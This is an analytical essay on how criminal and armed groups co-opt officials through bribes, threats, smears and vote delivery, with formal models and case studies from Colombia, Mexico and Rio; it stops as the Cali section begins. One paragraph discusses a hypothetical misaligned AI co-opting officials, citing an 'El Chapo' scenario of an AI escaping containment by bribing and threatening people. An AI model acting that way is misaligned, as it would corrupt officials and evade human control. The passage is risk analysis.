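# How Cartels, Mafias and Insurgents Co-opt Public Officials

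## What co-optation by groups without state power is

Drug cartels, mafias, paramilitaries and insurgents operate in countries they do not govern, and few of them could last long without help from public officials. A trafficker needs a customs officer to let the truck through, and a mafia family that lives off public works needs a mayor to sign the contract. Co-optation means getting an official to serve an outside group's interests while he keeps his office, which distinguishes it from murder, forced resignation and coups. A cartel pays a judge who is still on the bench because the police obey his rulings and would not obey a trafficker's orders.

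Co-optation originally meant an organization giving some power to outsiders who might otherwise threaten it. The sociologist Philip Selznick devised the term in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), according to the encyclopedia entry *co-optation*. Research on dictatorships also treats co-optation as something done by those in power. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, defines it as the capacity to tie strategically relevant people, mainly officers and businessmen, to the ruling elite. Cartels reverse this direction, since they are outsiders who tie officials to themselves. *Illicit Networks Reconfiguring States* (Garay Salamanca, Salcedo-Albarán and de León-Beltrán, 2010), a study of court files from Colombia and Mexico, adds that either party can make the approach, since candidates and officials have also sought out armed groups to use their capacity for violence.

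The same study distinguishes co-optation from state capture, a term economists applied around 2000 to companies that paid bribes to influence the drafting of laws in post-communist Eastern Europe. That concept assumed that lawful businesses bribed the central government for economic gain. In Colombia, by contrast, armed groups wanted protection from prosecution as well as money. They kidnapped and killed as well as bribing, or instead of it, and they tended to start in town halls and provinces, where institutions were weaker.

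### What each kind of group wants

Most cartels want the state to leave them alone. In *Criminal Politics* (2017), a survey of relations between states and organized crime, Nicholas Barnes stresses that even the groups that kill policemen do it to influence enforcement and protect their illicit markets, not to take over the state or break away from it. In *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars*, which compares Mexico, Brazil and Colombia, Benjamin Lessing finds that cartels mostly practise violent corruption, in which they threaten or attack law enforcers to make them accept bribes, or accept smaller ones. Violent lobbying, which is rarer, targets political leaders or the public to change law or policy.

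Paramilitary groups have often wanted a share of the state's revenue. In Casanare, a Colombian province that had received oil royalties for more than two decades, officials and outlawed groups together stole or misspent most of the budget, according to Garay Salamanca and colleagues. On the Atlantic coast, the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia, the country's most powerful paramilitary organization, took large portions of public budgets, manipulated elections and got its people into Congress. Colombians call the scandal over pacts between politicians and paramilitaries *parapolítica*. The Italian mafias fall between cartels and paramilitaries, since they want both public contracts and police who ignore their crimes.

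Insurgents want to replace the state, so an official who helps them win helps abolish his own job. To co-opt him, they have to promise him safety or a place under the new rulers.

These categories overlap. Insurgents traffic drugs, and former paramilitaries in Colombia became trafficking gangs after they demobilized. Barnes thinks criminal and political motives are close to impossible to separate in practice. Some traffickers also govern, and Duncan (2022), in *Beyond 'plata o plomo'*, interprets corruption in Colombia's drug regions as a payment that traffickers make to act like a parallel state, which goes well beyond being left alone. Sometimes officials have more power than the criminals. In a state-sponsored protection racket, they withhold law enforcement, or use it against a rival, in return for a share of criminal profits. The usual example is Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary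 Party (PRI), which held national power for 71 years.

What a group must ask of an official depends largely on what it wants. A group that wants to be left alone needs the official to do nothing, and a patrol that never happened leaves no paperwork. A group that wants a rigged contract needs the official to sign something. An insurgent commander may ask an official to hand over an entire police post, which the whole district will notice the next morning.

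### What a government has that these groups lack

A government that wants someone's loyalty can appoint him to a post with a salary and a title. He can accept it in public and expect to keep it because the law protects his position. The dictators Gerschewski studies hand out patronage, but they also use parties, parliaments and elections, which settle quarrels within the elite and show the ruler which local bosses are loyal and competent. A cartel can offer a seat in a lawful institution only if it already controls someone with the power to grant one.

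No court will enforce a bribe. The official can take the money and raid the group's warehouse anyway, and the group can skip the second payment or come back every month with a bigger request. According to the sociologist Diego Gambetta, whose account Barnes relays, the Sicilian mafia grew out of a similar lack of enforcement in the mid-nineteenth century, when feudal institutions were giving way to formal property rights and people wanted private protection because the new Italian state could not yet credibly guarantee their dealings.

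A government has police, so it can arrest a minister who betrays it, try him and imprison him for twenty years. A criminal group can kill or ruin someone who betrays it, but it has few punishments in between.

So the groups find other ways to hold officials to a bargain. They deal with the same official repeatedly, so that each side has future business to lose. They work through a broker, often a lawyer, a politician or a retired officer, who arranges the deal and vouches for both sides. They keep compromising material, such as recordings, documents or knowledge whose release would ruin the official. Governments do this too. Gerschewski describes how Burma's military junta systematically collected incriminating evidence on its own officers in case it needed to discipline them. The groups also use force. Much of the evidence on co-optation bears on whether the other three methods can hold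 an official to a bargain without it.

### What they can offer or inflict, and on whom

Cartels, mafias and insurgents co-opt low-ranking officials mainly with money. A modest regular payment buys a patrol officer's control of a street or a prison guard's control of a gate. When a whole police station takes part, with collection days and shares based on rank, this is called syndicated corruption. Senior officials in the same services receive larger sums and provide more in return. Barnes notes that the head of Mexico's federal anti-drug agency worked for a cartel in the 1990s. In 2009, a cell of senior Honduran police officers murdered the country's antidrug chief on a trafficker's orders.

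A single decision by a judge or prosecutor can determine whether a trafficker spends years in prison, and everyone knows who made it. Judges and prosecutors are therefore classic targets of *plata o plomo* ("silver or lead"), the offer of a bribe combined with a threat of punishment for refusing it. Formal models show why combining bribes and threats works better than using either alone. Judges are also vulnerable to exposure because their standing depends largely on a reputation for honesty.

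Criminal groups have more ways to co-opt mayors and governors than any other officials, and in Latin America they have shifted their attention to them, as Will Freeman of the Council on Foreign Relations describes in Americas Quarterly's *Latin American Organized Crime's Real Target*. Until the 1990s, traffickers who wanted political influence typically targeted presidents and ministers. Then decentralization gave local politicians control of police and lucrative contracts, while campaigns grew more expensive and the national parties that used to pay for them weakened. Criminal groups stepped in to fund campaigns. In the past decade, Mexico has imprisoned five former governors for ties to organized crime, and the United States has extradited two more.

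Local politicians also want quiet streets, and a gang that dominates a district can provide or disrupt them. El Salvador's two main gangs could offer order only because they were the ones disrupting it. Violence plummeted during their negotiated 18-month truce, then rose higher than before when the truce collapsed.

Armed groups co-opt legislators mainly through vote delivery, which means supplying a politician with votes in return for favours or lax enforcement. Rio de Janeiro's *milícias*, armed groups formed largely by serving and former police that control and tax neighbourhoods, have given several city politicians large voting blocs. Barnes cites an estimate that Sicily's Cosa Nostra openly endorsed between 40 and 75 percent of the officials elected in the west of the island from 1950 to 1992, and others that put organized crime's share of campaign money at 70 percent in eastern Guatemala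 and 90 percent in Honduras. Such estimates are rough, as the width of the Sicilian range suggests, and the Honduran figure is unaudited. Threats work less well on legislatures because frightening one deputy does not change a law that needs a majority. This is presumably why traffickers who wanted new laws have tried to frighten whole countries.

Instead of persuading existing officials, a group can also infiltrate the government by placing its own members or allies in jobs ranging from police recruit to member of Congress. This solves the problem of bargains that can't be enforced, at least for a while, because the official and the group have the same interests from the start. The official may still change his mind once he has the salary and privileges of office.

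### Does the method need violence?

Three questions put to each case separate the methods that depend on violence from those that might not:

1. Did the group use violence on officials?
2. Did it hold violence in reserve?
3. Would the method have worked for a group that could hurt nobody?

An attack on an official or his family counts as using violence, and a threat, even an unspoken one, counts as holding it in reserve. A police chief who accepts an envelope of money from the people who shot his predecessor is under threat, whatever the courier says. The same envelope from a smuggler with no gunmen is only a bribe, though the two payments would look identical in bank records.

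The last question is a counterfactual and much harder to answer, because violence can support a deal without being directed at the official. A group may use violence to protect the drug route that funds the bribe, or to produce what it offers the official, as when armed men tell a neighbourhood how to vote. Without the gunmen, the group would have no votes to deliver, even though the politician who benefits was never in danger.

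Evidence that a group stopped fighting does not settle the question either. Lessing finds that Brazilian traffickers moved to nonviolent strategies once the authorities adopted conditional repression, meaning policing that hits a group harder when it uses violence, but those traffickers kept their rifles. The companies in the state-capture literature are a cleaner comparison. *Criminal Financing of Politics, Institutional Co-optation and State Reconfiguration* (Garay Salamanca and Salcedo-Albarán, 2026) describes them as operating without armed control of territory or organized violence. They got tax breaks and favourable rules with money alone. But they were also lawful businesses with bank accounts, lawyers and a reason to meet ministers, all of which a clandestine group lacks.

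People who study AI risk care about the harmless group because they worry about a misaligned AI, a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend. Such a system would hold no office and command no police, so it would have to get whatever it wanted from a government through officials. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the arguments that AI systems might seek power and escape human control, and Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that the danger does not require abilities far beyond human ones. Chris Said directly compares AI to organized crime in *The El Chapo model of AI containment* (2023). He notes that drug lords have run their businesses from prison. By his account, Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán of the Sinaloa cartel bribed nearly everyone in his Mexican jail and ordered the murder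 of a guard who got in his way. The comparison is weakest on violence, because Guzmán had killers outside, a fortune, and a name that officials already feared, and an AI would start with none of these. Said's own scenario has to give the AI a company's security system or a loyal employee before it can threaten anyone with violence. But an AI would also have advantages Guzmán lacked, since it could talk to vast numbers of people and run as many copies of itself. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* discusses a separate worry, for which cartels are a poor guide, that executives or officials who already hold power might use AI to seize the rest.

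### Why the evidence on secret deals is skewed

Corrupt bargains mostly come to light when something goes wrong, such as when a partner informs, the police find a ledger, or a new government has reasons to investigate the old one. Bargains that hold don't reach trial. Garay Salamanca and colleagues mapped criminal networks entirely from judicial files, and they acknowledge that this "judicial truth" is narrower than what happened and that new data would change the maps. Their method ranks people by how many recorded contacts they have, so someone prosecutors pursued for years is likely to look more central than someone they never noticed.

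Court records are probably thinnest where co-optation has gone furthest, because the investigators may themselves be afraid or taking the group's money. In the Mexican state of Guerrero, more than half of the prosecutor's employees who had to undergo background checks refused or failed them, Freeman reports. Hackers published Mexican military documents showing that army intelligence believed at least three governors had staffed their administrations with organized crime figures or made deals with cartels. The governors denied it, and federal prosecutors opened no follow-up investigation.

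Murders are easier to count, but they are also a misleading measure of co-optation. Ten candidates for local office were killed in Chiapas and Michoacán during Mexico's 2024 elections, and hundreds more withdrew before the vote. Some will have withdrawn for ordinary reasons and others because of threats, which datasets of killings don't record. Garay Salamanca and Salcedo-Albarán argue that violence can fall once a criminal network has thoroughly co-opted local institutions, so a peaceful town may be one that no cartel wants or one that a cartel already runs.

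Testimony can also be biased, because a mayor on trial has reason to say he acted out of fear rather than greed, and a gangster who wants a shorter sentence has reason to implicate a senator.

Death counts and bribery files err in opposite directions on whether co-optation needs violence. Death counts exaggerate the role of violence because killings are more likely to make the news than quiet monthly payments. Bribery files understate it because an official may have agreed out of a fear that nobody put into words. Nobody knows the size of either error, so agreement between two sources with different biases is stronger evidence than a large number from one.

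## Formal models of bribes and threats

Court files and murder counts both distort the picture of co-optation, so formal models help show what a criminal group gains from being able to hurt an official. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) sets out the standard model, in which a single group can offer a bribe and threaten a punishment at the same time, and chooses how much of each to use. Earlier economic models treated politicians as auctioneers who sell favours to the highest bidder, and did not include threats.

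### The official's choice and the group's

An official earns a wage w and controls something the group wants, such as a contract or a decision not to prosecute. The group makes him one offer. If he does the favour, he receives a bribe b. If he refuses, he suffers a punishment p. Doing the favour also costs him an amount c, which covers his conscience, the trouble of keeping the deal secret and the risk of getting caught. He ends up with w + b − c if he accepts and w − p if he refuses, so he accepts when

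b ≥ c − p

The bribe and the threat together have to add up to the official's cost, c. If c is 10, the group can pay him 10 and threaten nothing, or pay him 5 and threaten harm worth 5.

Some officials can't accept at any price, because they are honest or because a superior or a journalist happens to be watching them. The group can't tell who they are in advance, so it makes everyone the same offer. If γ is the share of officials who are able to accept, and π is what the favour is worth to the group, its expected profit is

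γ × (π − cost of the bribe) − (1 − γ) × (cost of the punishment)

The group pays a bribe each time an official accepts its offer, but it pays for a punishment only when an official refuses. It therefore spends little on threats where most officials yield. In June 2002 the FARC, Colombia's main guerrilla army, told 463 mayors to resign or risk kidnapping and assassination. Two months later two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. Forced resignation is not co-optation, but the same reasoning about expense applies, and a former guerrilla turned analyst called the tactic "tremendously cheap and efficient".

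### A worked example

Suppose that a bribe of size b costs the group βb²/2 and a punishment of size p costs it ρp²/2. Because these costs rise with the square of size, large bribes and severe punishments are disproportionately hard to arrange. The parameter β is high where banks and auditors are vigilant, and ρ is low for a group with many gunmen. Let c = 10, γ = 0.5 and β = 1.

A group that can only bribe has to pay the full 10, which costs it 10²/2 = 50. It ignores any favour worth less than 50.

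A group that can also punish will substitute threats for bribes until the last unit of each adds the same expected cost, which happens when γβb = (1 − γ)ρp. With these numbers, that means b = ρp. If ρ = 1, the bribe and the threat are both 5. The bribe costs the group 12.5 per favour. Because half of all officials refuse, the group also carries out one punishment for every favour it gets, which costs another 12.5, so the smallest favour worth pursuing is 25. If punishment is four times as expensive (ρ = 4), the bribe is 8, the threat is 2 and the smallest favour worth pursuing is 32 + 8 = 40.

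| What the group can do | Bribe | Threat | Smallest favour worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe only | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Bribe, and punish at high cost (ρ = 4) | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| Bribe, and punish cheaply (ρ = 1) | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Bribe, and punish cheaply, where nine officials in ten can accept (ρ = 1, γ = 0.9) | 1 | 9 | 5 |

The top row shows a group that cannot hurt anyone. It can still bribe officials, but it has to pay them more, so it tries only when a lot is at stake. A smuggler with a load worth 30 would bribe the customs officer if he could hire gunmen cheaply, but not if he had no gunmen. Threats therefore increase corruption as well as fear.

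Threats also make bribes smaller. The economist Gordon Tullock was puzzled that lobbyists spend so little compared with what they get from politicians, and Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that threats may account for part of the gap. A small bribe in a court file could therefore mean that the official was afraid. It could equally mean that he had few scruples and little chance of getting caught (a low c), and the size of the payment alone is not enough to tell which.

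When the group can only bribe, the payment exactly covers the official's cost of accepting, so he is left with his wage, w. When it can also threaten him, he is left with his wage minus the harm threatened, w − p, whether he accepts or refuses. In the model, people choose between public office and a private job that pays according to their ability, and the state hires the ablest applicant. If the post pays 30 and comes with a threat worth 5, anyone who could earn more than 25 elsewhere stays away. Earlier economists had worried that the prospect of bribes would instead lure talented people out of business and into government. Researchers have since tested the link between officials' pay and attacks on them in Italian towns.

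Even making bribery cheaper can leave officials worse off. If β falls from 1 to 0.5 in the example with cheap punishment, a group that was already active switches towards bribes and cuts its threat from 5 to about 3.3, so its official is better off. But the threshold also falls, from 25 to about 17, and groups that used to leave officials alone start making offers with threats attached. Whether the average official gains depends on how many of these new groups there are.

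A government could raise salaries to compensate, but Dal Bó and colleagues think the raises might have to be enormous where the threats are physical. They think the money might be better spent on making threats harder to carry out. Colombian judicial employees seem to have agreed when they went on strike in 1989 for bulletproof vests, armoured cars and metal detectors instead of better pay.

### Lead without violence

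Punishment in these models need not be violent. Dal Bó and colleagues include smear campaigns and legal harassment, because the model requires only that the official end up worse off after refusing. They point to Russia in the 1990s, where seven of the eight largest industrial groups had significant media interests and could damage the reputation of almost any minister. A group with no gunmen but a friendly newspaper therefore has a finite ρ and belongs somewhere in the middle of the table.

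Unlike violence, a smear works only if people believe it. If everyone knew that a cartel slandered the officials who turned it down, an accusation would be a sign that the official was honest. Dal Bó and colleagues argue that smears still work as long as real journalists and prosecutors also accuse people and the public can't tell where a particular charge came from. This suggests that false accusations work best where the press and the courts still have some credibility.

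When a model also counts lawsuits as threats, immunity from prosecution can reduce corruption. Immunity shelters officials who take bribes, but it also protects honest ones from charges that a group has arranged. If groups could only bribe, immunity would always make corruption worse. With both bribes and threats, it increases corruption where courts catch most bribe-takers and throw out most false charges, and reduces it where courts do neither. In 2002 the president of Argentina's central bank, Mario Blejer, asked for immunity for the bank's directors, partly because he was struggling to recruit good ones while banks could so easily sue their regulators. Congress refused and he resigned.

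### Whether officials believe the threat, and who names the price

The 2006 model assumes that the group will carry out its threat, even though punishing an official who has already refused costs money and gains the group nothing. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models a group that deals with officials one after another. Each official thinks there is some chance that the group is "tough" and always punishes refusals. An ordinary group that lets a refusal go unpunished reveals that it isn't tough and has to pay the full price from then on, so it punishes early refusals to keep later officials uncertain.

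In one example, doing the favour costs an official 3, and the punishment would cost him 1.3 and the group 1. If the group approaches ten officials in turn, the first six accept 1.7 each. The bribe then rises, because a group with few officials left to impress has less reason to punish anyone. A reputation for toughness helps the group even when there are only two officials and they have only a very small initial suspicion that it is tough. The assumption that officials believe the threat is therefore fairly safe for a well-known cartel, but less safe for a group that has to stay anonymous, since the second official must know who punished the first. Neither model covers an official who takes the money and then breaks his word.

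The assumption that the group holds all the bargaining power matters more. In the example, a harmless group that wants a favour worth 200 pays the official 10. If he named the price instead, he could ask for 20, which would cost the group the entire 200. Dal Bó and colleagues say their results hold when officials have some bargaining power, but a policeman who has just caught a trafficker has a lot. The trafficker who ran Rio de Janeiro's largest favela, or slum, said he regularly paid half his revenue in bribes. An arrested boss in the Mexican state of Veracruz put his payments at $2.5 million a month, about three quarters of what he took in.

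### Hiding and fighting

Lessing's *Bribes and Bullets* (2016) starts from the policeman's point of view. Lessing objects that the group in the earlier model could be any lawful lobby, since the state isn't trying to destroy it. He also writes that nobody gets hurt in that model because every offer succeeds. That isn't quite right, because the group punishes everyone who can't accept, but he is right that the state never retaliates.

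In Lessing's model the policeman demands a bribe, and the cartel pays or refuses. If it refuses, he makes the bust and the cartel loses a share of its profits. The policeman doesn't know exactly how much the cartel earns, so he sometimes asks for more than the bust would cost it, and the cartel refuses.

Suppose a policeman knows only that a cartel's profit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that a bust would take 20 percent of it. He needs at least 10 to make up for the risk and guilt of accepting a bribe, and the cartel would never pay more than 20. His best demand is halfway between, at 15, which the cartel pays when its profit is above 75, or a quarter of the time. If a government crackdown raises the loss from a bust to 40 percent, the most the cartel would pay rises to 40 and the policeman's best demand rises to 25. The cartel then pays 37.5 percent of the time, so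 the crackdown makes bribes both larger and more frequent.

So far the cartel has responded to enforcement only by hiding, Lessing's term for fleeing, stashing the goods and staying anonymous. It could also fight, by shooting back or taking revenge. Suppose a fight costs the policeman 20 in fear and injury. The lowest price he will accept is now minus 10, meaning he would pay up to 10 to avoid making the bust. Before the crackdown he asks for only 5, and the cartel refuses and fights a quarter of the time. After the crackdown he asks for 15, and the cartel fights 37.5 percent of the time.

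The crackdown increased violence because the policeman fears the cartel (20) more than he fears his conscience and the anti-corruption investigators (10). If he feared the cartel less, the same crackdown would have reduced the fighting. Lessing therefore expects crackdowns to backfire where corruption is rampant and bribe-takers have little to fear from their own side.

Fighting can also help a cartel by protecting its drugs, and Lessing admits that this defensive motive is hard to separate from the wish to frighten the police. In Rio in 2007 and 2008, police killed about 40 civilians for every officer they lost, which doesn't look like successful intimidation. But killing an officer after he has made an arrest can't save the shipment, so at least that kind of violence must be meant to scare others.

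Lessing (2017), in *Modeling Violent Corruption and Lobbying*, distinguishes six outcomes, depending on how the cartel responds to enforcement and how often bribery succeeds.

| Bribes succeed | The cartel hides | The cartel fights |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Peaceful enforcement | Violent enforcement |
| Sometimes | Hide-and-bribe | Fight-and-bribe |
| Always | State-sponsored protection | Coerced peace |

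The two outcomes in the bottom row look the same from outside because both involve few arrests and few police deaths. Under state-sponsored protection, officials are in charge and collect large bribes, whereas under coerced peace the police are too frightened to enforce the law and take whatever the cartel gives them. Lessing classes Colombia in the early 1980s as coerced peace, when officials were too afraid of Pablo Escobar's Medellín cartel to prosecute him. The rival Cali cartel preferred to hide and bribe.

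The bribes and threats described above are violent corruption, whereas Escobar's bombings and kidnappings against extradition were violent lobbying, which Lessing models as a war of attrition between cartels and political leaders. Successful violent lobbying benefits every trafficker, including those who contributed nothing, whereas a cheap bribe benefits only the cartel that pays it. Violent lobbying is therefore difficult to sustain while cartels are at war with each other. In press reports from Mexico and Brazil, Lessing counted about a third as many bombings, arson attacks and other terror tactics as attacks on enforcers. In Colombia, the two were about equal.

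### Conditional repression

After the crackdown in the example, police take 40 percent of the cartel's profits whether it hides or fights. The cartel loses about 17 on average in bribes and seizures if it hides and about 12 if it fights, so it will fight as long as its guns cost less than 5. If the police instead take only 10 percent from a cartel that hides, and still 40 percent from one that fights, hiding costs the cartel 5 on average, so it hides instead of fighting. Bribery also stops, because the most the cartel would pay to avoid a bust is now 10, which is no more than the least a policeman would accept.

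This is conditional repression, and Lessing's main claim is that enough of it always ends the fighting. Very heavy repression of everybody would also end it, by making the guns needed to intimidate the police too expensive, but few states have the resources for that or would be allowed to try. An anti-corruption drive alone can backfire, since a cartel that can no longer bribe officials cheaply may threaten them instead.

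Conditional repression has drawbacks. Traffickers who avoid violence get richer, corrupt police lose income, and politicians have to explain why they are tolerating drug sales. A group that is unable to fight would benefit most, because it would get the leniency without giving anything up.

### Mexico

Lessing's account of Mexico begins with the decades of PRI rule, when a federal police agency, the DFS, collected bribes from traffickers and punished those who attacked officials. According to American grand-jury testimony, police agencies had marijuana weighed in front of them so they could charge by the pound, which removed the uncertainty that makes deals fail in the model. When police arrested the leading trafficker, Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, in 1989, allegedly at a meeting to negotiate a bribe, he neither resisted nor took revenge.

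After the PRI began losing elections, different parties controlled the municipal, state and federal police, and nobody could promise a cartel leniency on behalf of all of them. President Felipe Calderón, who took office in 2006, then deliberately attacked every cartel at once. Killings between cartels and the state rose about tenfold during his term.

The timing fits, but much else was changing in those years. Many Mexican officials think the attacks on police and soldiers were a by-product of the war among cartels, or attempts to protect shipments. Lessing checked monthly figures for each Mexican state and found that killings between cartels and government forces were only weakly related to killings among traffickers or to drug seizures. He concedes that this evidence is far from conclusive.

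The closest thing to a test came late in Calderón's term, when the government quietly concentrated on the Zetas, the most brazen cartel. The Zetas began hanging banners that played down their hostility to the state, and a captured leader testified that he had ordered his men in Veracruz to lie low. But the government was also capturing their commanders, so the Zetas may just have been weaker.

Mexico's recent fall in murders is even harder to interpret. Americas Quarterly's *Mexico’s Homicides Are Falling, but a Broader Violence Crisis Persists* (2026) credits President Claudia Sheinbaum's security strategy for the decline, but extortion and disappearances remain rampant, so it is not clear that the cartels have switched to hiding.

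### Rio's pacification policy

Rio comes closer to an experiment, because the state changed its policy on known dates in known places. For decades police had raided the favelas and shot at traffickers whether or not they resisted. In 2007 police killed a record 1,330 people in armed confrontations. From 2008 the state government announced in advance which favela it would occupy, giving traffickers time to leave or disarm. It then stationed permanent Pacifying Police Units (UPPs) there, with orders to prioritize preventing violence over arresting dealers. When journalists filmed drug sales in an occupied favela, the security secretary, José Beltrame, replied that the dealers didn't appear to be armed and that this mattered far more than a few packets of cocaine.

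Traffickers mostly stopped shooting. In November 2010, 2,700 police and soldiers moved into the Alemão complex, where about 1,000 traffickers had gathered. Beltrame had privately expected "traumatic violence", but the operation took a few hours and three people died. A year later the state took Rocinha, the city's largest favela, without firing a shot. One rival explanation is that the new units, staffed with fresh recruits, won over the residents. Lessing replies that the traffickers changed their behaviour too suddenly for that to be the cause, and that in many places they did so before the new units arrived.

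Magaloni, Franco Vivanco and Melo (2019), in *Killing in the Slums*, report that killings by police fell by more than 68 percent between 2008 and 2013. Part of the policy was telling the police to shoot less, which weakens this drop as evidence for Lessing. The number of officers killed is a better guide to the traffickers' behavior, and it also fell, from 43 in 2003 to 7 in 2011.

Magaloni and colleagues also compared favelas that had received a unit with those that had not yet received one. They estimate that the units cut fatal police shootings by 45 percent overall, but the results varied with the kind of gang in charge. Armed clashes and homicides fell where rival gangs had divided a favela between them, and where a single gang both fought the police and abused residents. Extortion and robbery fell where a gang colluded with the police to prey on residents. Violence rose where a gang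 had kept order, whether it fought the state or paid it off. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Pacification Police Units in Rio de Janeiro*, a summary of evaluations, reports that security improved in about 60 percent of territories and worsened in 40 percent.

These findings are a problem for Lessing's model, because Magaloni and colleagues class his two best examples, Alemão and Rocinha, among the types where violence rose. The model can partly explain this. A gang that was already bribing the police and avoiding shootouts had little to gain from a promise of leniency, and the occupation broke up an arrangement that had worked for it. The model is less able to explain the results for gangs that had been fighting, since those are the gangs that conditional repression should have calmed.

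The gains also didn't last. In 2017 police in the state killed 1,127 people, almost as many as in the years before the policy began. Lessing thinks repression became less conditional after 2012 because the state occupied more favelas than it could train officers for. Magaloni and colleagues point to abuse by the units' own officers, which turned residents against them, and to social spending that soon ran out. The two accounts are compatible, since officers who abuse people regardless of what they have done also make repression less conditional.

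Traffickers also had reason to doubt that the leniency would last. A state that offers leniency needs a reputation for keeping its word as much as a cartel needs one for carrying out its threats. Under a small forerunner of the policy in 2001, police left dealers in a handful of favelas alone if they did not carry guns openly, sell near schools or employ children. Homicides there fell to zero in the first year. In 2003 the government replaced the commander with a hard-liner, the raids resumed and the gangs went back to shooting.

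## A paired comparison of the Medellín and Cali cartels

The Medellín and Cali cartels dominated Colombia's cocaine trade in the 1980s and early 1990s and became famous for treating officials in opposite ways. Pablo Escobar's Medellín cartel murdered judges, policemen and a justice minister, while the Cali cartel, run by the brothers Gilberto and Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela, preferred to bribe officials. Both sold cocaine under the same laws, and both feared extradition to the United States more than punishment by a Colombian court. Differences between countries or markets therefore can't explain why they fared differently, so comparing them is a useful test of what violence adds to bribery.

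The Medellín and Cali cartels started as partners. In 1981 the M-19 guerrillas were kidnapping traffickers for ransom, and as many as 200 traffickers met to pool money, men and weapons in a joint force called Death to Kidnappers. It worked secretly with army and police units and killed dozens, perhaps hundreds, of guerrillas and their associates until M-19 left the traffickers alone. In *The Logic of Violence in Criminal War* (2012), Lessing argues that Escobar concluded from this that force would work on the state as it had on the guerrillas, while the Cali leaders concluded that the state would tolerate traffickers who did its dirty work. The two groups still divided the American market peacefully for several years.

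### Medellín's war over extradition

Escobar combined bribes and murder well before he was trying to influence legislation. After he was arrested for cocaine smuggling in 1976, he offered the judges "silver or lead", meaning a bribe or a bullet. When the case still seemed likely to reach court, he had the arresting officers killed.

In 1982 Pablo Escobar, a leader of the Medellín cartel, got into Congress as the alternate for an elected member. When the justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, began investigating drug money in politics, Escobar tried at first to ruin him without violence. According to Rubio's *Colombia*, a history of drug money in the country's politics, Escobar had a trafficker write a cheque for Lara Bonilla's movement and meet him on video, and an ally presented the cheque and the video in Congress. The smear failed, and Lara Bonilla pursued the traffickers harder and got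 Escobar expelled from Congress. Escobar had him murdered in April 1984.

President Belisario Betancur had publicly promised not to extradite Colombians, and Escobar's cousin had helped pay for Betancur's campaign. Betancur dropped the promise at the minister's funeral. Medellín's leaders fled to Panama, where they offered, through a former president, to leave the drug trade and invest their money in Colombia if the government gave up extradition. The talks collapsed, and Rubio reports that the politician who had arranged them then told Escobar that threats would do more than bribes to prevent extradition.

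Over the decade Escobar's men killed some 30 judges, more than 400 policemen, a governor, an attorney general and the director of a national newspaper. In August 1989 they killed Luis Carlos Galán, the favourite to become president and a supporter of extradition. President Virgilio Barco declared war on the cartel and began extraditing traffickers by executive order. Escobar offered Medellín's street criminals several thousand dollars for every policeman they killed. He also bombed the intelligence agency's headquarters, and investigators blamed him for a bomb on an airliner that César Gaviria, Galán's replacement as candidate, had planned to take. Gaviria wasn't on board, but the bomb killed 110 people.

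The violence tracked government policy fairly closely. *The Implications of Colombian Drug Industry and Death Squad Political Violence* (Riley 1993) uses a database of nearly 2,000 political killings from 1986 to 1991, which RAND researchers compiled from published sources. Killings by the drug trade rose when the government stepped up enforcement in 1989, rose again and spread to civilians when the government went after the leading traffickers in 1990, and subsided after the two sides agreed terms for surrender late that year.

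But the crackdowns were often responses to murders. Rafael Pardo, a former defence minister, points out that governments turned to extradition after the deaths of Lara Bonilla and Galán, and that traffickers kept killing even when extradition was ruled out. Lessing thinks Pardo overstates his case, since Escobar killed Galán largely because Galán was promising to extradite him. Lessing attributes the killings that had nothing to do with extradition to violent corruption, which Escobar practised alongside violent lobbying. A policeman chasing Escobar was a danger to him whatever the law on extradition.

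Kidnapping finally moved the government. In July 1990 Escobar's group, which called itself the Extraditables, declared a truce, and Gaviria, now president, offered concessions to traffickers who surrendered. Escobar then took hostages from the Bogotá elite, including a former president's daughter, the editor of the newspaper *El Tiempo* and two of Gaviria's cousins. Friends and relatives of the captives, including two former presidents, lobbied Gaviria on Escobar's behalf. Although officials insisted there was nothing to negotiate, they spent almost nine months negotiating the details of Escobar's confession and his prison. Unlike murdering judges, taking hostages gave Escobar something to bargain with, because he could free them when the government kept its word.

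In 1991 an elected assembly was writing a new constitution. On the day it approved a ban on extraditing Colombians, Escobar surrendered and moved into a prison built to his specifications. In an open letter that July, the Extraditables announced they had disbanded their military organization.

Escobar's victory lasted about a year. He ran his business from the prison and had associates killed, including senior members of his cartel who had refused to help pay for his war. When the government tried to move him in 1992, he escaped easily. Police found and killed him with American help in December 1993.

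### Counting the violence in three countries

Lessing's cross-country data help show how unusual this campaign was. Terror tactics such as bombings and arson were far more common in Colombia than in Mexico or Brazil. *Violent-Event Data* (2017) describes how research assistants read newspaper reports of cartel-related violence and broke each event down into actions, such as an assassination, a kidnapping or an arson attack. For each action, they recorded who did it, whom it affected, and the deaths, arrests and seizures that followed. They labeled any exchange of lethal force between two or more groups a "clash", and they have coded some 30,000 events. The last column of the table shows how Lessing describes the amount of violent lobbying in each country.

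| Country | Newspaper | Years | Violent lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | *El Tiempo* | 1984–1993 | Intense |
| Mexico | *Reforma* | 2002–2012 | Relatively rare |
| Brazil (Rio de Janeiro) | *O Globo* | 2002–2012 | Occasional |

In *Logics of Violence in Cartel–State Conflict* (2017), Lessing attributes the difference between Colombia and Mexico partly to Death to Kidnappers, which had already united Colombia's traffickers when the fighting began. This made it easier for them to share the burden of a campaign that would help them all. Such a campaign also requires a law that traffickers have some chance of changing. Extradition was an open question in Colombia for a decade, whereas President Calderón had staked his reputation on Mexico's crackdown and could hardly abandon it in response to a bombing.

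The coders relied on one newspaper per country, and national papers probably give more space to a bomb in the capital than to a policeman shot in a small town. Escobar had also kidnapped the editor of the paper that supplied the Colombian data. But a preference for bombs would have inflated the count of terror tactics in all three countries, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The larger problem is that newspapers report visible violence, and the Cali cartel tried to hide its own.

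### Cali's payroll

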